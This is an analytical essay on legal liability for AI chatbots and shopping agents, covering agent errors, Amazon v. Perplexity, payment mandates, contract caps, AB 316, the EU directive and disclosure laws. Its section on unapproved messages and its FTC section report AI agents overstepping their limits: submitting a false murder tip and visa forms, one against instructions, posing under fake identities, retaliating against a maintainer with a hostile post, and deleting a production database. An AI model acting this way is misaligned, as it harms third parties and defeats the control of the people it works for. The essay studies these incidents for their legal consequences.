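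- She takes reasonable steps to return the towels, or destroys them if the shop tells her to.
- She has not used the towels or received any other benefit from them.

The shop cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can easily prevent the right from arising by showing a page where the customer reviews the order before paying. Most shops do this.

When an agent makes the mistake, the user has two problems. The first is that the section covers "an error made by the individual," and Ruth typed nothing wrong. She could reply that the agent is her tool, so its error is hers, just as a typo caused by a stuck key would be. That is a reasonable reading, but she is still likely to lose because of the second problem, which is that the shop's review page offered a chance to correct the order and her agent clicked past it. Ruth could argue that she had no real chance because she never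 saw the page, but the test in the statute is what the shop's program provided, and it did provide the page.

§ 10 works better when the agent belongs to the seller's side. Amazon has tested a feature called Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app (Patel, 2026, *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*). A customer who mistakenly asks it for 11 towels is dealing with another company's program, as § 10 requires. If it orders them without first showing her a summary, she has a good claim to undo the purchase.

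Outside these situations, § 10 refers the parties to their contract and to the general law of mistake, which mainly helps a buyer whose error the seller should have noticed. For example, a shop should probably notice the error in an order for 1,000 towels to a private apartment. Only an individual can use this right, so the section does not cover businesses that buy through agents. The federal E-SIGN Act, on which New Yorkers rely, has no equivalent provision.

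### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may not want to deal with agents at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. They disputed, among other things, whether the agent had to identify itself. A browser normally sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the program. Patel reports that Amazon complained Comet did not identify its agent this way, so Amazon could not distinguish it from a human shopper. Perplexity argued that an assistant has the same rights as the user who directs it. It told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

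Having agents identify themselves would affect contracts as well as access. A shop that knows it is dealing with a program can ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, and will find it harder to claim later that it thought the customer had placed the order personally. The shop could also use the information to shut out a rival's agent, which Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to do.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a user's permission does not override the site's refusal. She wrote that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," as quoted by FKKS. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges in that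 case gave the example of someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which does not have to let the visitor in just because the friend gave permission.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. But her order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

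The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the statute "contemplates access by a person" and that Comet's agent is a tool, so the user was the person accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions but, on the evidence before the judges, never connected to Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason.

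Smith held that Amazon had probably sued the wrong party under these statutes, not that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. The reasoning of *Power Ventures* could still apply to a company that logs in to customers' accounts from its own servers. Rijo notes that Amazon can also set rules for agents in its terms of service. A rule that agents must identify themselves would then be a matter of contract, and because customers have accepted those terms, a customer whose agent hides its identity might be the one who breaks them.

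On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case has returned to the district court. Later that month, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it challenges the fact on which the August ruling depends. Amazon has meanwhile blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. It doesn't need a court order to do this as long as it can recognize the agent.

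The August ruling does not decide who has to pay for what Comet buys. But if judges used the same reasoning in a contract case, Ruth could hardly argue that someone else had booked the hotel.

### Messages that nobody approved

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken several unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" among them.

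In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the disclosure, adds that the page did not describe a suspect.

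The police could not tell that the tip came from Anthropic or Claude. The model wrote as a possible witness who did not exist, and apparently left the name and contact fields empty. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police department said the tip arrived on July 18, its system flagged it as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable.

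Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, buy things, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions." That gap explains how the model could submit the tip, but it would not amount to actual authority to do so. A human assistant given the same instructions would not have concluded that the employer wanted false evidence in a murder case. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offense while knowing that one has none, and nobody at Anthropic knew about this tip until two months later.

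The federal form was probably a visa application. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) that Anthropic's tests produced 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when they came to light. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice versions of the site had failed to load. A visa application is made in an applicant's name, so these forms presumably described people who did not exist or had not applied. In a later article, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Cross reports that Anthropic had explicitly told the agents not to submit the federal form. If so, the agents had no authority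 to submit it, whereas their instructions did not cover the police tip.

Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring. The cases occurred in tests, with no outside user whose name the model could have used. They are still relevant to personal agents, because Ruth's agent can also fill in forms and can put her name on them.

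Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had lowered the model's safeguards, so the incident is better evidence of what the model can do than of what an ordinary user should expect.

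In February 2026, a privately run agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, turned the code down, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The person who ran the agent later wrote anonymously that they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. In one respect, Shambaugh was worse off than the hotel in Lisbon, which has Ruth's name and address.

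### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment companies have started to include records of what the user authorized in purchases. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and American Express. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what a user has approved. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the signing key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since.

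In the 2025 version, a user who is present when the agent buys something signs a cart mandate, which lists the items and the price. If Ruth wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It specifies what the agent may buy, the maximum price and the deadline, and includes the agent's restatement of her request. The bank and card network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

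Card networks have related schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its requests to a shop, so the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. Such a signature would address Amazon's complaint about identification, but only for agents that take part.

| Record | Good evidence that | Leaves open |
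|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | Someone with the user's key approved these items at this price | Whether the user read the seller's terms |
| Intent mandate | The user allowed purchases of this kind within these limits | Whether the purchase is what the user meant |
| Payment mandate | An agent took part, with or without the user present | Why the agent chose this purchase |
| Agent token or signed request | A particular agent made the request | What the user had told it to do |

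An intent mandate is about the best evidence of express authority a seller could have. But a hotel that has seen a limit of $180 cannot claim it believed the limit was $220. If Ruth signs a mandate with a $200 limit and then tells the agent in the chat not to go above $180, the hotel can hold her to a price of up to $200, because it has seen only the mandate.

The mandate is weaker evidence of what Ruth meant. If she asked for "somewhere quiet near the center" and the agent restated this as "a central hotel," her signature shows that she approved the second phrase, perhaps without noticing the difference. The signature also cannot show who was holding her phone, or whether hidden text on a web page steered the agent toward a bad deal within the limits. Patel's warning that authorizing a charge does not prove the user accepted all the terms attached to it also applies here.

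Mandates could matter most when a user disputes a charge. Under US federal law, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. The statute defines unauthorized use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Ruth's bank would therefore have to answer much the same questions as a judge in her dispute with the hotel, and it could answer some of them from a signed mandate. The bank could also follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and argue that no other person used the card, because the agent was only Ruth's tool.

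A payment mandate doesn't cover messages that involve no payment, such as a police tip or an email agreeing to rent an apartment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a verifiable record of delegation that could cover these too. But the recipient would have to check the record, and a landlord who gets a normal-looking email from Ruth has no reason to look for it.

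## How the loss is divided between developer, deployer and supplier

After a customer has won money from a deployer, the deployer can try to recover it from the company that supplied the chatbot, and the supplier can try to recover it from the model's developer. These later claims depend mostly on contracts that the customer has never seen. (A developer that publishes its own answers, as Google did in the Munich case, has no business customer to share the loss with.)

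### From the shop to the supplier

Suppose a woman opening a hotel asks Sofia how long she has to return furniture, and Sofia tells her 90 days. The woman buys 40 sofas from Oak & Son at $2,000 each. Her plans fall through, and on day 60 she wants to return them. A judge holds the shop to the 90 days, so it refunds her $80,000. It can resell the used sofas for only $50,000, so it loses $30,000.

Oak & Son rents Sofia for $200 a month from a supplier we'll call Brightdesk. The shop complains that the chatbot ignored the 30-day limit in the system prompt. That may well be true, but the contract will probably defeat most of the claim. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for AI agents, suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, which often protects them even when the customer has configured everything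 correctly. They also usually exclude liability for lost profits and "consequential" losses, and cap liability for any other losses at the fees the customer has paid.

The "as is" clause alone could leave the shop with nothing. If Brightdesk had promised in writing that the chatbot would follow the shop's return policy, Brightdesk would argue instead that the $30,000 is a consequential loss. The shop could reasonably respond that having to honor a false reply is the most natural result of a chatbot giving one. But even if the shop wins, the cap limits its recovery to a year's fees, or $2,400.

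An indemnity would help more, because it is a promise to cover someone else's liability to people outside the contract, such as the hotel owner in the shop's contract with Brightdesk. But suppliers' standard indemnities are narrow, according to Clifford Chance. They may cover a claim that the software infringes someone's copyright or patent, but typically not misleading information that an AI agent gives the buyer's customers. Using a contractor did not protect Aesthetify from the consumer association's claim, and whether the contractor has to reimburse Aesthetify also depends on their contract.

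The shop also needs evidence. Many contracts give the customer no right to see the supplier's logs or to demand help with an investigation. Without Brightdesk's records, Oak & Son may be unable to show that the 30-day line was still in the prompt on the day of the chat.

Judges do not enforce every cap on a supplier's liability. In many American states a cap will not protect a supplier that was grossly negligent, and English judges can strike down an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms even when both sides are businesses.

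### From the supplier to the developer

Brightdesk pays a developer $60,000 a year for the model that runs Sofia and its other clients' chatbots. If the developer is Anthropic, neither side is liable for indirect losses, and total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the last 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, an entry in its database of companies' terms. The database lists clauses of this type for 285 of 352 platforms.

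OpenAI's terms for businesses are similar. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, neither party can claim indirect damages from the other, liability is capped at 12 months' payments, and disputes must go to arbitration. Another ConductAtlas entry gives the cap as 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas quotes wording that exempts gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities from the cap.

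In the sofa case, the developer hardly needs its $60,000 cap, which is twice the shop's loss. Brightdesk's own cap has already reduced the shop's claim to $2,400, and Brightdesk cannot recover more from the developer than it has lost. A company that caps its own liability therefore also reduces the loss it can pass on to its supplier.

Brightdesk may not get even the $2,400, because it has to show that the developer broke a promise. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the supplier's customers to Anthropic's terms and warns them not to rely on factual statements in outputs "without independently checking their accuracy." An employee drafting a report can follow that warning, but a shop can't check a chatbot's reply before the customer reads it. A supplier that knows of the warning and builds a customer-service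 chatbot anyway will therefore have trouble blaming the developer for an invented return period.

The developers' indemnities do not cover this loss. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the company indemnifies businesses that build on its models against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, which does not include claims over a false promise about returns. Even for infringement claims, ConductAtlas quotes an exception for output that someone has modified or used in combination with non-OpenAI products, and this could apply to most chatbots that suppliers build.

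Anthropic's business customers must also indemnify the company. The clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, covers outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A system prompt is an input, so if the hotel owner sued Anthropic over the false reply, and an old policy pasted into the prompt had caused it, Anthropic could ask Brightdesk to pay for its defense. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also make the customer the owner of the outputs "as between the parties." This settles who may use the text but does not bind outsiders such as the hotel owner.

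The table shows who ends up bearing the $30,000 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Shop | Brightdesk | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "as is" clause defeats the shop's claim | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Brightdesk broke a promise, and its cap applies | $27,600 | $2,400 | $0 |
| The developer also broke a promise to Brightdesk | $27,600 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Brightdesk was grossly negligent, which lifts its cap and its exclusions | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

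Merchants sometimes deal with a developer directly. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to merchants that send OpenAI their product data, limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

Clifford Chance thinks businesses buying expensive or custom-built systems may be able to negotiate higher caps and wider indemnities, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not. A shop that pays $200 a month is in the second group, so it would do better to follow the firm's other advice and limit what the system can do. For instance, it could have Sofia display the returns page instead of describing it.

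The hotel owner has not signed any of these contracts, so their caps do not limit what she can claim. She could sue Brightdesk or the developer for negligence, but American courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's purely financial loss, and suing the shop is easier.

### The defense that California and Utah removed

California's Assembly Bill 316 added § 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers the developer, Brightdesk and Oak & Son. Since the claimant can be a business, Brightdesk could not use the defense against the shop either.

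The bill was a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before they voted, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with such a defense. The analysis gives *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, but quotes a news report that wrongly attributes the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system worked. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text preserves every other defense, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) adds that claimants must still prove every element of their case.

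Oak & Son could contest causation by showing that the hotel owner had read the correct returns page before ordering, so Sofia's answer made no difference. The developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a dispute over one furniture shop's return period. Brightdesk could point out that the shop's manager had pasted last year's policy into the prompt, which is evidence of comparative fault.

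Comparative fault divides the damages in a negligence case by percentages. Say the shop refuses to take the sofas back, and the hotel owner sues the shop and Brightdesk for careless misstatement. The jury finds that she has lost $30,000 and puts 20 percent of the fault on her, 50 percent on the shop and 30 percent on Brightdesk. She recovers $24,000. California generally lets a claimant collect the full award for a financial loss from any liable defendant, so she could collect the whole $24,000 from the shop. The shop could then ask Brightdesk for its $9,000 share, and Brightdesk would presumably reply that their contract caps its liability at $2,400. AB 316 does not affect that argument, because the cap does not depend on whether the AI acted autonomously.

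The limits of the forbidden defense are less clear. "The model made up 90 days, and nobody could have predicted it" can be both a claim about the model's autonomy and evidence about whether the error was foreseeable. The sensible reading is that a company may cite a model's unpredictability to show that it took reasonable care, but not to argue that nobody is responsible because the machine caused the harm. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because the claimant could not show that the company had been careless, and a statute like California's would not have changed that.

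Utah's rule is narrower but mentions statements explicitly. Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of violating a statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement." The rule does not extend to ordinary contract or defamation claims. It also applies only to systems with "non-scripted outputs," so it does not cover a chatbot that follows a script, as Air Canada's may have done in 2022. This exclusion matters little to consumers, because a company that wrote the script can hardly blame the chatbot for it.

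### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives some injured people a claim against manufacturers that no contract can exclude or cap. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable, so an injured person might be able to sue both Brightdesk and the developer of its model.

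The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If a case is so technical that the defect or the link would be excessively difficult to prove, judges can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely.

The Directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any of this damage, does not by itself trigger liability. This excludes the losses from nearly every false promise in a sales chat. The hotel owner has lost money on sofas that are in perfect condition, and a traveler in Moffatt's position has only paid too much for a ticket. Both would still need a claim under national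 law on contracts, misstatements or unfair competition.

Bad advice can also cause physical harm. Suppose Sofia tells a customer to remove a stain with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, and the fumes injure him. The Directive covers the injury, but its preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it hurt her ankle. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

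Brightdesk would compare Sofia's advice to the column. The customer could answer that a newspaper prints a columnist's advice, whereas this software is built to produce the advice. The customer's argument seems better, but the Directive is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in compensation claims involving AI, which could have helped people with financial losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

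### Mobley v. Workday

An American case about job applications raises the possibility that a supplier is directly liable to the people its software affects. Workday sells employers software that screens applicants. Derek Mobley and others allege that the software disproportionately rejects people because of their race, age or disability. Workday responded that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it was not the applicants' prospective employer.

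The federal court in Northern California let the case against Workday proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make Workday their agent. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

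The agent in this theory is the company Workday, not its software, so the objection that a program cannot be an agent does not apply.

According to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the claimants' lawyers, the court gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which eligible applicants could join until March 7, 2026. Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination statute does not let applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but harms older people more, HR Dive reports. In June 2026 the court granted part of another Workday motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software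 discriminates.

The theory would not make Brightdesk liable for a promise that binds Oak & Son, because an agent who makes a contract for a known principal normally is not a party to it. The theory could matter when the promise does not bind the shop. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, anyone who purports to make a contract for a principal implicitly guarantees having the power to bind that principal. If Brightdesk were the shop's agent and lacked that power, a disappointed customer could claim the value of Sofia's promise from Brightdesk, unless the customer knew that Brightdesk had no authority or Brightdesk had told the customer that it gave no such guarantee. A judge would first have to accept that Brightdesk was doing the shop's work and not just renting out software. That is harder to show for a chatbot that the shop instructs than for a system that decides which applicants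 go forward.

### The FTC chairman's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he rejected the idea that AI agents are independent actors. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he intends to resist the notion that these tools "break loose" and "have wills and desires of their own." He said "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

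With a chatbot, the wielder could be the developer, the supplier or the shop. Ferguson's record suggests he would usually look first at the company that uses the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. He did support a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

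By that reasoning, the FTC would hold Oak & Son responsible for Sofia's false replies, and would pursue the developer mainly if it had misrepresented how accurate its model was. But the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that Ferguson suggested developers should be liable when they themselves instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

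Companies can be responsible for what an agent does even if nobody told it to do it. Ferguson also said that when companies claim an agent broke loose, the audit trails show that somebody had told it to do what it did, but that is not always so. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds, although its instructions included explicit safety rules. Nobody had ordered the deletion, though the token had been left where the agent could reach it. The case against a company is stronger if it doesn't depend on finding such an order.

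Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but on September 30 a senior FTC official announced an investigation in which the agency would demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Oak & Son could use the same logs against Brightdesk if its contract lets it see them.

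### What insurance covers

A business that cannot recover from its supplier may turn to its insurer. An ordinary general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, including defamation. It generally does not cover a purely financial loss like the shop's $30,000, whether or not AI caused it.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote a broad version that removes all three kinds of cover and a narrower one that removes only the kind that includes defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use either version, so whether a company is covered when its chatbot defames a competitor depends on its policy.

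Professional liability insurance covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in a company's services, so it is the natural policy for Brightdesk. Such policies commonly exclude obligations the company took on by contract, so the legal basis of a claim can decide whether the insurer pays. Brightdesk is more likely to be covered if a judge awards damages for a careless misstatement than if the judge enforces the 90 days as a term of the sale. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which removes cover for practically any use of AI.

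Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla introduced one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy could pay if a model update raised Sofia's error rate from 5 to 15 percent. It might pay nothing if a chatbot invented a single return period but was still as accurate overall as the insurer had expected.

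## Which identities and personas the law rewards

Contracts and insurance determine which company bears a loss, but usually no company bears the loss until a customer makes a claim. Many people don't pursue small sums, so a company may find it cheaper to tolerate its chatbot's false promises than to prevent them.

### An illustrative sum

As an illustration, suppose a large retailer's chatbot handles a million chats a year and makes a false promise in 0.1 percent of them. If each of the 1,000 false promises costs a customer $650, customers stand to lose $650,000. If a tenth of those customers claim compensation and the retailer pays them all in full, it pays $65,000.

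A supplier offers a safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and would stop 80 percent of the errors, preventing $520,000 of losses. But the retailer's own payments would fall only from $65,000 to $13,000, a saving of $52,000, so it does not buy the safeguard.

In general, a safeguard pays for itself only if

N × p × L × c × s > K

where N is the number of chats, p the share that contain a false promise, L the loss from each, c the share of affected customers who claim, s the share of errors the safeguard stops, and K its cost. With the other figures unchanged, c would have to rise from 10 percent to about 38.5 percent.

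Handling claims costs money too. The safeguard would prevent 80 claims a year, so it would break even if each claim cost the retailer $2,500 in total. A claim that goes to court could easily cost that much, but the retailer can avoid the court expense by paying promptly.

| What the retailer faces in a year | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected customer in ten claims | $65,000 | $13,000 | $52,000 |
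| The same claims, plus $200,000 in fines for breaching a court order | $265,000 | $53,000 | $212,000 |
| The same claims, plus 300 lost customers worth $800 each in future profit | $305,000 | $61,000 | $244,000 |
| A group claim that compensates every affected customer | $650,000 | $130,000 | $520,000 |

If the safeguard reduces every kind of cost by 80 percent, as assumed in the table, it is worth buying in every case except the first.

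Fines can be large, up to €250,000 under the Hamm order. However, courts can impose them only for breaching an order that someone has already won, and the order covers only particular statements. German fines of this kind go to the state, so they don't compensate customers who have lost money.

Even an uncertain group claim could change the decision. If there is a one-in-three chance that everyone recovers their loss, the retailer's expected payments are $260,000 and the safeguard saves $208,000. But group claims over chatbots face obstacles. The customers will have had different conversations, each may have to prove that they relied on the false promise, and many American consumer contracts require individual arbitration.

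The effect on reputation is the hardest to estimate. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults in which four out of five said that service affects their loyalty to a brand, and more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the survey, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do. Their top complaint was also that bots don't understand them, not that bots promise too much. Customers who never find out that a promise was false have no reason to leave over it.

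### Names, pronouns and characters

If a company tries to reduce its exposure by having its chatbot avoid "we," the chatbot's words are still the company's. Aesthetify's chatbot wrote about the two directors by name, in the third person, and the Hamm judges still treated its replies as the company's own conduct. "We take sofas back for 90 days" does sound more like the shop speaking than "Oak & Son's policy is to take sofas back for 90 days," and Hinojosa mentions that chatbots "speak in the business's voice" as one reason not to let standard disclaimers protect the business.

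The wording can affect which claim a customer has. "We will take it back" is a promise, which may become part of the contract. "The policy is 90 days" is a statement of fact, and if it is false, the customer may have to claim for misstatement. With that claim, a buyer who paid a fair price for the sofa could recover little or nothing. The law therefore slightly favors a chatbot that describes policies over one that makes promises, although a judge may well treat a policy stated during a sale as a term of the contract.

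Giving a chatbot a human name does not change whether its statements are attributed to the company either, but it makes the customer's reliance on them easier to justify. The man who negotiated with BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, took it for a salesperson. A customer who believes that has no reason to wonder whether a model made up the price.

Companies have commercial reasons to accept that risk. The field experiment *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a bot or a human. When customers weren't told which it was, the bot sold as well as proficient staff. Telling them before the conversation that the caller was a bot cut purchases by about 80 percent. The calls were highly structured and took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so the effect may be smaller now. Even a fraction of that drop in sales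 would cost a large retailer more than $65,000 a year.

Oak & Son could instead replace Sofia with a character that nobody would mistake for a person, such as a cartoon owl called Ollie. If Ollie wrote, "I own Oak & Son," few customers would believe it. But using a separate character would not shift responsibility away from the shop. Grok has its own name, manner and account, and the Hamburg court still held xAI responsible for what it posted. Readers might take a comic character's statements less literally, which could help against an American defamation claim, but the shop would still want customers to take its returns policy seriously.

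### Disclosure laws

The European Union's AI Act requires most chatbots to identify themselves as AI. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems in July but left these duties in place. Providers of generative systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to meet one of them, the duty to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect.

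Under the Act, the provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The provider can be the company that develops a system, or one that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If Oak & Son rents a standard product from Brightdesk, Brightdesk is probably the provider. If the shop commissions its own chatbot and presents it as Oak & Son's, the shop may be the provider.

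The transparency obligation has an exception when the use of AI is obvious from the context, but a company should not depend on it. The European Commission completed its official guidance on July 20, 2026, with the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* points out that the exception is narrow. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. An introduction such as "I'm Sofia, an AI assistant" is easy to write and safer than relying on customers to recognize that an owl persona is software.

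More elaborate personas bring more duties. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that uses a realistic AI avatar as an adviser. Users must know that the avatar is an AI, and its generated speech and appearance must carry a machine-readable mark. If the system reads customers' faces and voices for signs of stress, customers must know that too. If it also publishes market commentary on matters of public interest without substantive human review, a fourth duty applies.

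The Act's rules on deepfakes cover some imitations of an owner. If xAI gave Grok a copy of Musk's voice or face, xAI would have to disclose that the result was artificial. The definition covers images, audio and video, so a written reply that uses "I" to mean Musk is not a deepfake. The duty to label AI text on matters of public interest could still apply to a post like Grok's reply about Epstein, and readers would at least learn from the label that Musk had not typed it. But nothing in Article 50 requires an assistant to disclose whose opinions it is repeating or whether it has authority to make a promise.

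California's AB 1609, a new law on customer-service chatbots, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers who live in California. Such a business may not represent that its chatbot is human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, which is more likely when the chatbot has a human name, the business must also clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a telephone bot has to make it aloud.

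During regular business hours, customers must also be able to ask for a person. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed only five minutes.

CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of business groups, asked lawmakers to reserve penalties for systemic, repeated or willful violations and to spare "isolated or inadvertent agent errors." The enacted law meets part of that request. A company that uses commercially reasonable methods satisfies the good-faith standard for connecting customers to staff, and power cuts and computer outages can excuse a failure. The ban on posing as human has no good-faith standard. A company could argue that a hallucinated "Yes, I'm a real person" was an unforeseen event beyond its control, but customers predictably ask whether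 the assistant is human, and the company could have addressed that question in the system prompt.

The penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If each conversation counted as a separate violation, which the law does not specify, a chatbot that claimed to be human in 100 conversations could cost its deployer $995,000. That is about 15 times what the retailer in the illustration pays for 1,000 false promises. The law would then give large companies a much stronger reason to make sure a chatbot is truthful about being an AI than about the company's return policy.

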